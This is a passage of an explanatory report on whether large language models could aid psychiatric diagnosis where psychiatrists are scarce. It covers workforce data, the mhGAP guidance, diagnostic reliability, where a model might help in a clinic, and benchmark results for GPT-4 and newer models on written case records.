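# Language models as aids to psychiatric diagnosis where psychiatrists are scarce: safety, reliability and the evidence needed

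## Who diagnoses mental illness where there are few psychiatrists?

Psychiatric diagnosis means deciding whether a person's distress or behaviour amounts to a mental disorder and, if so, which one. In rich countries, a psychiatrist or family doctor usually does this. In much of the rest of the world, it falls to non-specialist health workers: nurses, clinical officers (mid-level clinicians who do much of a doctor's work), general doctors and community health workers, most of whom have had little psychiatric training. Many people with a mental disorder never get a diagnosis.

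Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, might help these workers as diagnostic aids. A diagnostic aid is software that suggests, ranks or checks diagnoses while a human remains responsible for the decision. Whether LLMs would improve diagnosis depends a good deal on what happens now without them and on how well psychiatrists diagnose.

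### The shortage

The World Health Organization (WHO) surveys health ministries every few years about their mental health services. For its *Mental Health Atlas 2024* (2025), 144 of its 194 member states responded. The median country has 13.5 specialised mental health workers per 100,000 people, counting psychiatrists, mental health nurses, psychologists, social workers and a few smaller groups. The richest countries have roughly sixty times as many of these workers per person as the poorest.

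| Country income group | Mental health workers per 100,000 (median) | Psychiatrists per 100,000 (median) | People with psychosis who used a service in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 0.1 | 8% (3 countries) |
| Lower-middle | 2.4 | 0.3 | 23% (5 countries) |
| Upper-middle | 19.3 | 1.7 | 54% (4 countries) |
| High | 67.2 | 7.0 | 54% (10 countries) |
| All | 13.5 | 1.5 | 41% (22 countries) |

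A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is one psychiatrist per million people, so a country of 20 million has about 20 to cover every kind of mental illness and every age group. Specialists for children are even scarcer. The median low-income country has one specialised child and adolescent mental health worker, of any profession, for every two million inhabitants.

The workforce figures come from the ministries and probably miss some private practitioners, but the gap is too large for any plausible undercount to explain. The figures in the last column are much less reliable. Psychosis means a loss of contact with reality, as when a person hears voices or holds fixed false beliefs, and it's among the conditions that families and neighbours are most likely to notice. WHO discarded the data from 64 of the 86 countries that reported on it because the numbers were incomplete or impossible. The remaining data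 cover only three low-income countries, so "8%" is best read as "very few". WHO calls the estimates indicative.

Using a service also doesn't guarantee adequate treatment. WHO cites an estimate that only 9.1% of people with depression worldwide received at least minimally adequate treatment in 2021, and that the rate was below 5% in 90 countries. Vigo, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries*, analysed surveys of nearly 57,000 people and found that 6.9% of those with a mental or substance use disorder received effective treatment.

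### From the village to the psychiatrist

No low-income country can train enough psychiatrists soon, so the usual answer is task-sharing, in which trained and supervised non-specialists do work that specialists would otherwise do. WHO's task-sharing programme, the Mental Health Gap Action Programme (mhGAP), dates from 2008 and has two main documents. The *Mental Health Gap Action Programme (mhGAP) guideline*, now in its third edition, sets out which treatments the evidence supports. The *mhGAP Intervention Guide for Mental, Neurological and Substance Use Disorders* (2016) turns such recommendations into flowcharts that a nurse can follow, with separate modules for depression, psychoses, epilepsy, dementia, substance use and other conditions. By WHO's count, health workers use these materials in more than 100 countries and more than 20 languages.

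In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 32-year-old woman in a farming district of a low-income country has slept badly for two months, has headaches and has stopped going to the market. A community health worker who has come to see her baby notices the change and urges her to go to the health centre. The health worker has already taken the first step in diagnosis by deciding that something is wrong and that a clinic should deal with it. A neighbour might have blamed exhaustion or trouble in the marriage.

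A nurse at a health centre with a queue of patients sees a woman who talks about her headaches, because she thinks that is what clinics are for. If the nurse considers depression at all, the nurse follows the mhGAP flowchart and first checks for low mood or loss of interest lasting at least two weeks, and for difficulty in daily life. The nurse then checks for other explanations: anaemia, malnutrition, an underactive thyroid, and the effects of alcohol or of medicines such as steroids. Next, the nurse asks about past mania, a period of abnormally high mood and energy, which would point to bipolar disorder and different treatment. If the woman also hears voices, the nurse should consult a specialist.

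A health worker can assess a patient this way without a psychiatrist's training. The manual chapter *Assessing someone with a mental health problem* relies on core interviewing skills and gives advice for awkward situations, such as a crowded clinic or a patient who refuses to talk. But the assessment requires time, privacy and recent practice. The *mhGAP Training of Health-care Providers (ToHP) training manual* includes regular supervision and refresher courses among the conditions for good results, and supervision relies on the same few specialists whose shortage made task-sharing necessary.

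Even when a nurse recognises depression, the clinic may not be able to treat it. In Ethiopia, primary care clinicians who follow mhGAP usually treat mild cases with explanation, counselling and monitoring, and keep antidepressants for more severe ones, according to *Psychometric properties of screening questionnaires to detect depression in primary healthcare setting*. Many clinics elsewhere couldn't offer both. WHO's Atlas survey found that 79% of low-income countries train primary care workers in mental health, but only 16% have psychiatric medicines in more than three quarters of their primary care centres, and only 5% have psychological treatment in that many.

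If the nurse suspects bipolar disorder and refers the patient, she goes next to a district hospital, perhaps with a general doctor or a psychiatric nurse. The nearest psychiatrist may be a day's travel beyond that. A video call could spare her the journey, but only 21% of low-income countries reported telehealth services in use, against 82% of high-income ones. She will probably also pay for much of her care. At least three people with less training must each judge correctly that she should go further before a psychiatrist sees her, if one ever does, and most of the errors that matter happen during these earlier steps.

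### What goes into a diagnosis

Two manuals define the disorders. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). WHO publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*. Most health systems are adopting or will adopt its eleventh revision (ICD-11). WHO (2026) lists the 2024 volume of ICD-11 diagnostic requirements as its current manual for mental disorders.

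DSM-5 and ICD-11 differ in detail but share a method, which depression illustrates. The clinician first looks for symptoms. DSM-5 lists nine, including low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue, guilt and thoughts of death, and requires at least five, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. ICD-11 adds hopelessness and requires at least five of the ten. The clinician then checks that the symptoms have been present most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks, and that they interfere with work, family or other parts of life. DSM-5 also accepts marked distress, even without such interference.

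The last part, exclusion, is the hardest. The same symptoms can come from bereavement, bipolar disorder, thyroid disease, drinking or a medicine, and the clinician has to tell these apart. "Differential diagnosis" means both the list of possible explanations and the process of choosing between them. *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* recounts that the drafters of ICD-11 gave particular weight to these distinctions, including the one between illness and ordinary unhappiness.

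Usually no laboratory test can confirm a psychiatric diagnosis, but blood tests can help rule out other causes. At Kijabe Hospital in Kenya, the protocol for depression calls for at least a thyroid test and a haemoglobin measurement, along with questions about bipolar disorder, grief, alcohol and current medicines. If the tests come back normal, the patient's tiredness probably isn't due to anaemia or a failing thyroid. To decide whether it is due to depression, the clinician still relies on what the patient reports, what relatives add and what the clinician observes. Language models are attractive here partly because so much of this evidence is talk. This reliance on talk also makes culture and language important, because people may describe distress in ways that don't match a manual's categories.

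Two kinds of instrument make the process more uniform, and research on AI diagnosis often confuses them. One is the screening questionnaire, which picks out people who need a fuller assessment but does not diagnose them. An example is the PHQ-9 (the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire), which takes a few minutes. The patient rates how often each of nine depressive symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, and the ratings add up to a score between 0 and 27. A common cut-off is 10. The score does not account for past mania, a recent death in the family or thyroid disease.

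A structured interview such as the MINI (Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview) comes much closer to a diagnosis. A trained interviewer asks fixed questions about one disorder after another, follows up according to the answers, and checks duration, impairment and some of the exclusions. The SCID and the CIDI are longer interviews of this kind. Researchers often test a tool against one of these interviews or a psychiatrist's assessment, using it as the reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of the true diagnosis.

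The choice of cut-off makes a large difference. Fekadu, Medhin and colleagues (2017), in *Recognition of depression by primary care clinicians in rural Ethiopia*, gave the PHQ-9 to people attending primary care. Nearly half had depressive symptoms with a cut-off of 5, while about 11% of the same patients had probable major depression with a cut-off of 10. An LLM reported to detect depression with high accuracy may only be predicting whether a person's score will fall above or below such a cut-off.

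### How often experts agree

If two psychiatrists see the same patient, do they reach the same diagnosis? Simple percentages can mislead here, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore use kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians assess the same patients and each diagnoses depression in half of them. They would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree on 80% of patients, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and above that as almost perfect.

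*The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the draft ICD-11 on 1,806 adult patients at 28 centres in 13 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa and Tunisia. The 339 clinicians, 93% of them psychiatrists, had about two hours of training for each set of disorders. One clinician interviewed the patient while another observed and could ask more questions at the end. Each then recorded up to three diagnoses without consulting the other. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder (long-lasting, milder depression) to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder.

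That's a good result, but the study's design made agreement easier. Both clinicians heard the same answers, so the study measured whether they applied the criteria alike, not whether a patient would tell each of them the same things. Reed and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to find faults in the guidelines. In the earlier DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately at different times, and agreement was far lower. The difference suggests that much of the disagreement in everyday psychiatry comes from the interview, but it doesn't show that ICD-11 is the better manual.

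Some disagreement remains even when doctors diagnose from the same written case instead of an interview. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, sent written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries of Europe and South America. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis for each from a list of 30. Two doctors with the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 13% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 on a statistic related to kappa and suited to many raters. The doctors chose the reference diagnosis, which senior psychiatrists had settled beforehand, 66% of the time.

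| Disorder | Kappa, same interview (Reed and colleagues) | Kappa, separate interviews (DSM-5 trials) | Doctors matching the reference on written cases (Boberg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.87 | 0.46 | 37% to 54% (three cases) |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.84 | 0.56 | 94% |
| Depression | 0.64 (single episode), 0.74 (recurrent) | 0.28 | 88% |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.62 | 0.20 | 73% |

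Doctors did very well on written cases that described textbook bipolar disorder or depression, but badly when a case of schizophrenia included some other striking feature. In one such case, 41% chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. Fully trained psychiatrists agreed with one another barely more than trainees did, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

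An LLM's score on written cases means little without human doctors' scores on the same cases, since 70% might be excellent on one set and poor on another. Where the reference standard is a single psychiatrist's opinion, testers should not expect a perfect score, because a second psychiatrist wouldn't get one either. A panel's consensus or a structured interview is a more reliable standard, but it takes more of the specialists' scarce time.

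None of these clinicians resembles the nurse in the health centre. Reed and colleagues recruited patients at specialist and hospital-level services and excluded those who were intoxicated, seriously physically ill or at imminent risk of harm. Boberg and colleagues had no participants from Africa or Asia. These results show roughly what trained specialists can achieve, but such specialists are mostly unavailable in low-income districts.

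### What ordinary primary care misses

Two numbers describe how well a nurse, questionnaire or LLM detects a disorder. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who are flagged as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disorder who are not flagged.

Primary care clinicians in poorer countries miss most cases of depression. Fekadu, Demissie and colleagues (2022), in *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*, searched for all studies that compared clinicians' own diagnoses with a questionnaire, a structured interview or an expert's assessment. They found nine publications, covering 12 country samples and about 13,000 patients. In four of the 12 samples, clinicians had identified none of the depressed patients. Across the four samples in which researchers defined depression as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, clinicians detected 7.0% of cases, with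 a margin of error from 3.9% to 10.2%. Clinicians in high-income countries detect around half of cases, but rates vary widely. *Evaluation of the impacts of a district-level mental health care plan*, a study from rural Uganda, cites rates from 23% in Korea to 64% in Italy.

Fekadu and colleagues point out that the PHQ-9 is a screening tool and that some people who score 10 don't have depression. A clinician who rightly concludes that such a patient is anaemic and grieving would count as having missed a case, which surely makes detection look worse than it is. This can't explain the whole result, because two of the four samples with zero detection came from Malawi, where the researchers used the SCID, a full structured interview. The higher detection rates come from unusual settings. In an Indian study with 69% detection, two physicians did all the assessing and every patient was a man.

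Detection is low because patients report aches rather than sadness, stigma keeps some of them quiet, and clinicians with little training have other priorities. In the Ethiopian study, clinicians were more likely to recognise depression when it was severe or when the patient was suicidal, so the cases they missed were disproportionately milder. But over 95% of patients with probable depression left without that diagnosis, so clinicians missed many serious cases too.

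Training clinicians to detect mental illness has had mixed results. In the Ugandan district, clinicians initially detected 4.2% of depression cases and no alcohol use disorders. Detection improved in the first three months after brief training and then declined, possibly because knowledge and skills faded. In a trial in Malawi, training improved detection, but a similar programme in Kenya did not. A diagnostic aid has some appeal because it would remain available after the training ends.

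Fekadu and colleagues found only two studies that reported false alarms. Clinicians wrongly diagnosed depression in 0.7% of patients in rural Ethiopia and 10.9% in the Indian study. The Ethiopian clinicians also missed nearly everyone with depression. Both results are what one would expect of clinicians who rarely diagnose it. An LLM could easily achieve higher sensitivity by flagging more patients, but its specificity would almost certainly be lower. How much that matters depends on how common depression is among the people it assesses. Studies should also compare the LLM with a nurse using a printed PHQ-9, which costs next to nothing and would find many of the same patients.

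## Where in care could a language model help?

A model could help at almost any point between the waiting room and the psychiatrist. The table lists six possible roles in the order a patient would encounter them.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in the waiting room | The patient's spoken or typed answers | A score, or a flag for fuller assessment | The nurse, who decides whom to assess |
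| Prompting questions | The nurse's notes so far | Questions the nurse has not yet asked | The nurse, during the consultation |
| Interviewing | The patient's answers to the model's questions | A transcript, a summary and perhaps a likely diagnosis | The nurse, after the interview |
| Checking notes | The finished notes and the nurse's diagnosis | Warnings about gaps and a differential diagnosis | The nurse, before the patient leaves |
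| Choosing referrals | The findings, and a list of local services | Where the patient should go, and how soon | The nurse, then the receiving hospital |
| Summarising the case | Notes, transcript and test results | A page for a remote psychiatrist | The psychiatrist |

### Who can catch a mistake

Suppose the woman with headaches and poor sleep answers questions on a tablet while she waits. If the model wrongly flags her for depression, the nurse's assessment should correct the mistake, though it will take some time. A missed case is much harder to catch, because nobody is due to check the result. The nurse might still notice something, but a nurse with a full waiting room could easily take "not flagged" to mean "not depressed".

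Prompting the nurse during the consultation carries less risk. For example, the model might suggest asking whether the woman has ever had a spell of unusually high energy. A pointless suggestion wastes a moment. If the model leaves out an important question, the nurse is no worse off than without it, provided she or he still follows the mhGAP flowchart rather than relying on the prompts.

An interview by the model is riskier because every later step depends on it. If the summary doesn't mention past mania, the nurse would have to read the transcript to find out whether the woman denied it or the model never asked. The nurse also loses the chance to observe slowed movements or smell alcohol. *Generative AI for anxiety, depression and psychosis*, a call for research proposals from the British health charity Wellcome, notes that current models are worse than people at taking account of gestures,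 tone of voice and facial expressions. A model could miss these signs even if it asked all the right questions.

A language model could check a nurse's finished notes while the patient is still in the room, so the nurse can ask another question or reject a silly suggestion. AI Consult does this for general primary care in Nairobi (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*). But the model has only the notes, and if they say "headaches, two months" and nothing about sleep or mood, they give little basis for suggesting depression.

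A model could wrongly advise referral or wrongly advise against it. If the woman travels to the district hospital unnecessarily, the doctor there will probably realise, but she will already have paid the fare and lost a day's work. If she is suicidal and the model advises the nurse to send her home, only a follow-up visit could reveal the mistake, and that may come too late. The advice also has to fit local services. WHO has warned that a model might recommend to a poor country's health ministry an approach that suits only rich countries, according to AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'*. Similarly, a model might advise a nurse to arrange a same-day psychiatric assessment in a district with no psychiatrist.

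The remote psychiatrist is best able to spot a bad diagnosis, but has to work from the summary. If it leaves out the steroid tablets the woman takes, the psychiatrist has no reason to suspect them. The nurse could help by reading the summary before sending it and attaching the original notes.

### Adding a check or replacing an assessment

Prompts and note checks add to the nurse's own assessment, while an interview by the model, or a screening result that decides who sees the nurse, replaces part of it. A wrong suggestion from a prompt or note check reaches the patient only if the nurse accepts it, but when the model replaces the assessment, its errors can reach the patient without anyone reviewing them. The nurse's review also limits the benefit, because the nurse will reject some good suggestions.

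Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that out of 100 patients with depression, a nurse alone would recognise 10 and a model alone would recognise 70, and that their mistakes are independent. If the model checked the nurse's assessments, it would flag 63 of the 90 patients the nurse missed. If the nurse accepted two thirds of those suggestions, together they would recognise 52 patients. If the model replaced the nurse's assessment, it would recognise 70 but miss about 3 of the 10 the nurse would have recognised.

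Where nurses miss nearly everyone with depression, replacing them with a language model can look better if sensitivity is the only measure. It looks worse once false alarms among people without depression are counted, because no nurse would be there to filter them out. It also looks worse for conditions that nurses already recognise fairly well, such as obvious psychosis.

The distinction can gradually disappear in practice. If a nurse with forty patients waiting accepts every suggestion without reading it, the nurse has handed the assessment to the model, even if nobody planned this.

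### When no treatment follows

Suppose the same clinic has enough medicine and counselling time to treat 20 people with depression. If the number it recognises rises from 10 to 52, 10 more people get treatment and 32 get a diagnosis but no treatment. The clinic could do somewhat better by giving the 20 places to the people who are most ill. Many clinics in low-income countries have this kind of limit on how many people they can treat.

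A diagnosis can still help without medicine. It may spare the woman months of painkillers and repeated tests, and checking for other causes may reveal a thyroid problem that the clinic can treat. Some treatments also need few staff, such as structured self-help, which WHO recommends and people can do largely on their own. The evidence for it is strongest in depression and anxiety, and someone with psychosis would still need a clinician.

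Better detection doesn't necessarily need AI. The South First's *Depression screening in primary care could save 18,000 lives* describes a modelling study of adults in India in which health workers screen for depression with a simple two-step questionnaire. The researchers estimate that this could prevent more than 18,000 deaths. Any such benefit depends on treating the people the questionnaire identifies, and the same would be true if a language model identified them.

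### Projects for mental health workers

Much of the early interest was in training and supervision, not diagnosis. van Heerden, Pozuelo and Kohrt (2023), in *Global Mental Health Services and the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that many programmes train non-specialists briefly and then give them little or no supervision, an approach they called "train-and-hope". They suggested models could act as practice patients for trainees, review session transcripts and give feedback.

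The *Mental Health and AI Field Guide* (2025), by Google, Grand Challenges Canada and the McKinsey Health Institute, acknowledged that there had been only a few pilots and that many of its ideas were still theoretical. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 92 studies, also noted that few studies had evaluated models in real health care.

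More projects are under way, many funded by the charity Wellcome. Neuromatch's *Funded teams & projects* lists 14 teams in Wellcome's programme, six of which work in Kenya, Tanzania, Nigeria, India or Bangladesh. The grants pay for research rather than routine care, because Wellcome's rules allow controlled experiments with consenting participants but forbid real-world deployment, even controlled use through a health system.

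Three of the six are building tools for screening or diagnosis:

- In India, Wellcome's *Human-in-the-loop Evaluation of Assisted Depression Screening (HEADS)* is meant for non-specialists. The software will transcribe a clinical interview in any of five languages and translate it into English where necessary. It will then produce a summary, a DSM-5 diagnosis, a PHQ-9 score range, its reasoning and a confidence score. The team plans to develop it on 4,500 interviews. Psychiatrists will collect these, which may flatter the system, since a nurse's interview will often contain less to work with.
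- In Nigeria, Wellcome's *GENSCORE Project* will screen for depression and anxiety in Pidgin English, Hausa and Yoruba, using speech and text. The researchers plan to compare its results with a structured interview in 990 people.
- In Kenya and Tanzania, Wellcome's *FarajaMH* will screen for depression, anxiety and psychosis through conversation in English or Swahili. Its developers will test it only in a controlled research setting.

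The Bangladeshi team has avoided diagnosis, at least officially. It works with para-counsellors, who have several weeks to a month of training. Community health workers send people in distress to the para-counsellors, who hold four to six sessions with each person and refer some on to a psychologist or psychiatrist. According to Wellcome's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors*, the reason for the project is that para-counsellors with so little training may blame all distress on a single cause, such as money trouble.

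Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge*, gave a language model two roles that they call non-diagnostic: drafting responses from session summaries and answering para-counsellors' questions. So far they have tested it on records, not in live sessions. The next stage is a 24-month study at ten sites with about 450 clients and 15 para-counsellors, according to mPower's *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings*. The assistant will not talk to clients, but it will help para-counsellors "identify possible patterns of distress", which comes close to diagnosis and could go wrong in similar ways. For instance, a model may reduce the Bengali phrase "manoshik chap" to anxiety or depression, as the University of Toronto's *U of T-led project explores use of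 AI* points out.

The Kenyan project shamiriAI has developed software that transcribes recorded counselling sessions and rates the counsellors for their supervisors. The project grew out of a school programme in which young lay counsellors lead group sessions. These counsellors have reached more than 185,000 young people, according to Citizen Digital's *Shamiri Institute unveils AI-powered mental health platform for youth across Africa*. Lilan, Mochama and colleagues compared the software's ratings with those of human supervisors for 52 sessions at six schools in *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*.

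The results were mixed. On three of six aspects of quality, the software agreed with the supervisors' combined ratings at least as well as the supervisors agreed with one another. But on a different statistic, which depends on telling better sessions from worse ones, agreement was close to zero for every aspect. This is probably because most sessions got fairly high ratings, so the software could be roughly right about all of them without picking out the weak ones, which supervisors most need to find. A trial of whether the software improves counselling or students' mental health is still to come. In India, Wellcome's *Bridging the Treatment Gap with AI-Enhanced Supervision (BRIDGE-AI)* has a similar aim and will include a pilot trial.

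A project in Uganda is closer to a public service. Butabika Hospital (2025), the country's national psychiatric hospital, announced the launch of an AI call centre with Makerere University and a hospital in Tanzania. The centre is meant to support people in distress directly and reduce the load on staff. The announcement includes no results. *From Chatbots to Clinics*, published by Mexico Business News, reports that the head of the AI lab has described callers as helping to create an algorithm for therapy in local languages. It therefore seems safest to treat the AI as still in development, even though the call centre has opened.

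### People who ask a chatbot about themselves

Far more people already use AI for their mental health with no health worker involved. Yana, a therapy app popular in Latin America, has had 16 million downloads. mPower's *MEETA* describes an anonymous Bengali chatbot for young people in Bangladesh. Others ask ChatGPT. The South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that callers to Tele-MANAS, the Indian government's mental health helpline, increasingly talk to a chatbot before they call, and sometimes call on a chatbot's advice.

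When people ask a language model about their own mental health, they decide what to type and act on the answer without anyone else seeing the conversation, so a wrong answer is hard to notice. Dr Prerna Kohli, a psychologist in private practice, writes that the question that most often changes a diagnosis is whether the person has ever had a period of unusually high energy, and that almost nobody mentions this without being asked. Kohli also cites a survey in which 93% of young people who had asked AI for mental health advice found it helpful. But people might also find a wrong diagnosis helpful, so the survey doesn't show whether the advice was accurate.

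Experience of treatment seems to help people use chatbots sensibly. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions. The participants found chatbots useful for everyday worries and loneliness but not for trauma or suicidal thoughts, and they drew on past therapy to decide where the limits were. In the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026), another British user describes a relationship with ChatGPT that began to feel addictive. The user sent the conversation to a therapist, who told them to stop. Most people in a low-income district have had no therapy and have no therapist to ask.

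In allAfrica's *AI Can Open Door to Mental Health Care* (2026), Jean-Pierre Ndagijimana, a clinical psychologist in Rwanda, welcomes AI as an entry point to care for people whom stigma keeps away from clinics, but finds it very concerning as the end point.

### Is imperfect help better than none?

Juliet Nakku, Butabika's director, said at the launch of the call centre, "There are simply not enough mental health professionals to reach everyone who needs help." Nigeria has about 250 psychiatrists for more than 220 million people. Training enough of them would take decades, and people are ill now. On this argument, an AI aid should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get, which for most people with depression is no diagnosis, so a tool that would be unacceptable in a London hospital could still do a lot of good in a rural clinic.

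This is a strong argument, but the alternative is rarely no help at all. The patient may have a phone with ChatGPT on it, or a nurse who could use a printed questionnaire. Some help is also worse than none. A model that mistakes bipolar disorder for depression could lead a nurse to prescribe an antidepressant that triggers mania. Supporters can reply that these are reasons to test the tools against cheap alternatives, not to reject them in advance. That seems right, but it also means that scarcity alone can't justify using an untested tool.

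Critics object that if rich patients see psychiatrists and poor patients get software, the software may make that arrangement permanent. A finance ministry that can point to an AI tool in every clinic has less reason to pay for psychiatric nurses. Better software wouldn't fully answer this objection. The tool may also serve poor patients less well, since, as van Heerden and colleagues argue, models learn from text that is largely Western in outlook.

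One reply is that care from people with less training isn't necessarily second-class. Lilan and colleagues note that in randomised trials in Africa and South Asia, lay workers treated depression and anxiety effectively, sometimes about as well as professionals. But those workers had training and supervision, so the trials support investing in staff at least as much as in software. Another reply is that governments can invest in both. Rwanda has brought clinical psychologists and mental health nurses into its health centres, according to Ndagijimana, and an AI aid would not stop it from hiring more. A tool that finds many more patients might strengthen the case for hiring, because those patients would need treatment.

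It will be hard to tell whether governments would cut back until such tools are widespread, but the risk depends largely on what the tools do. Software that helps a supervisor look after more counsellors, or reminds a nurse to ask about mania, is useful only where there are counsellors and nurses. Software that interviews patients and decides who may see a nurse makes it easier to do without staff, so a health ministry should want much stronger evidence before adopting it. It would be wrong to deny nurses a useful prompt because their government ought to have trained more psychiatrists. But a ministry that adopts such a tool could reasonably commit to keeping its training budget and publish how many of the patients flagged by the tool went on to get treatment.

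## How well do models diagnose from written case notes?

Most studies of LLMs in psychiatric diagnosis give a model a finished text and ask it to name the disorder. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening or diagnosis. Fourteen used existing material such as hospital notes and interview transcripts, 13 used invented cases, and only two collected new answers from people during the study.

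Written cases are cheap to collect and easy to score, and they resemble one job a model might do in a health centre, which is checking a nurse's finished notes. But somebody has already decided what to ask the patient and what to write down, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model could assess a patient itself. The results also become outdated quickly, because a paper published in 2026 may describe a model that was already old when the researchers tested it.

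### Records from six Chinese hospitals

One of the largest tests on real patients used the records of 9,923 people admitted to six psychiatric centres across China between 2017 and 2024. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, deleted the admission diagnosis from each record. They gave the model the admitting psychiatrist's notes on the main complaint, the history of the illness and the findings of the psychiatric examination, and asked in one Chinese sentence for the most likely diagnosis.

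The reference standard was the diagnosis at discharge, which a senior doctor had confirmed. Pairs of psychiatrists marked each answer as exactly right, close or wrong, without knowing which model had produced it. Calling a manic episode "a mood disorder" counted as close.

GPT-4's diagnosis was exactly right for 71.7% of patients, close for 16.3% and wrong for 12.0%. The researchers ran the model in January 2025, when it was no longer new, so these figures are now out of date.

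| Patients | Number | Exactly right | Close | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 3,646 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 2,470 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Anxiety and stress-related disorders | 1,991 | 68% | 16% | 17% |
| Behavioural disorders beginning in childhood | 635 | 45% | 13% | 42% |
| Dementia and other organic disorders | 597 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| Substance use disorders | 243 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
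| Aged 17 or under | 1,881 | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 2,468 | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| Aged 36 to 59 | 3,695 | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| Aged 60 or over | 1,879 | 79% | 13% | 8% |

GPT-4's accuracy rose steadily with patients' age. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have longer histories, steadier symptoms and fuller records. If so, GPT-4 would probably have done worse with the few lines a busy nurse has time to write.

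Sensitivity alone can be misleading. GPT-4 recognised all eight patients who had autism or a related disorder, a sensitivity of 100%, but it also gave such a diagnosis to about 18 other people, most of whom had a behavioural disorder such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, was exactly right for 68.8% of patients, and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus for 69.3%. Models of such different ability probably score within three points of each other because the psychiatrist who wrote the notes had already done much of the diagnostic work. A psychiatrist who suspects schizophrenia asks about voices, follows up the answer and records it in the proper terms. The model then has to recognise a description already organised around a likely diagnosis. Models do much worse when they have to work through a whole consultation. In the simulated encounters in *MentalHospital*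 (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the best model trailed clinicians by 37 percentage points.

The choice of patients also made the task easier. The researchers dropped 2,896 records that were incomplete or had no clear diagnosis, though a nurse would most want help with unclear cases. All the remaining patients were ill enough to be in hospital, so the study couldn't measure how often GPT-4 would diagnose a disorder in someone who had none.

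Some notes may also have revealed the diagnosis, because the researchers left in the names of medicines. Doctors use lithium mainly for bipolar disorder and clozapine mainly for schizophrenia that other medicines haven't controlled. The researchers checked a sample of cases and found nothing that consistently revealed the diagnosis, but they didn't rerun the models with the medicines removed. They also didn't ask any doctors to diagnose from the same records, so it's hard to say whether 71.7% is good.

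### The right category but the wrong disorder

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a harder benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models). The benchmark, MentalDx Bench, contains 712 real records from medical centres. A team of 12 psychiatrists relabelled the records using ICD-11, giving each a broad category, such as mood disorders, and one of 76 specific disorders.

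The researchers gave 18 models each record and the list of possible labels. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, chose the right category for 81% of patients but the right disorder for only 54%. The corresponding figures were 81% and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 47% and 15% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

GPT-4 did better on the Chinese inpatients than much newer models did on MentalDx Bench, and the mix of cases probably explains most of the difference. About four in five of the inpatients had a mood disorder, an anxiety or stress-related disorder, or schizophrenia or a related disorder. MentalDx Bench spreads its cases more evenly, so rare disorders count for much more, and models must make finer distinctions between related disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% on anxiety disorders but only 40% on mood disorders and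 34% on schizophrenia and related disorders. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on which patients the researchers chose.

Depression and bipolar disorder are both mood disorders, so a model that mistakes one for the other still gets the broad category right. That may be enough for a nurse who only has to decide whether to refer someone, but choosing a treatment requires a more specific diagnosis.

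Psychiatrists also examined 360 of the wrong answers, 20 from each model. The most common errors were drawing the wrong conclusion from the symptoms (25%), failing to identify the condition (22%) and overlooking symptoms in the record (21%). Extra medical training did not always improve accuracy. ClinicalGPT-R1, a medical model, chose the right category for 36% of patients, 11 percentage points lower than the general model its developers built it from.

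MentalDx Bench leaves out patients with more than one disorder and those whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Both groups are common in ordinary practice, so even the lower of these scores may overstate how well models would diagnose patients there.

### Models against clinicians

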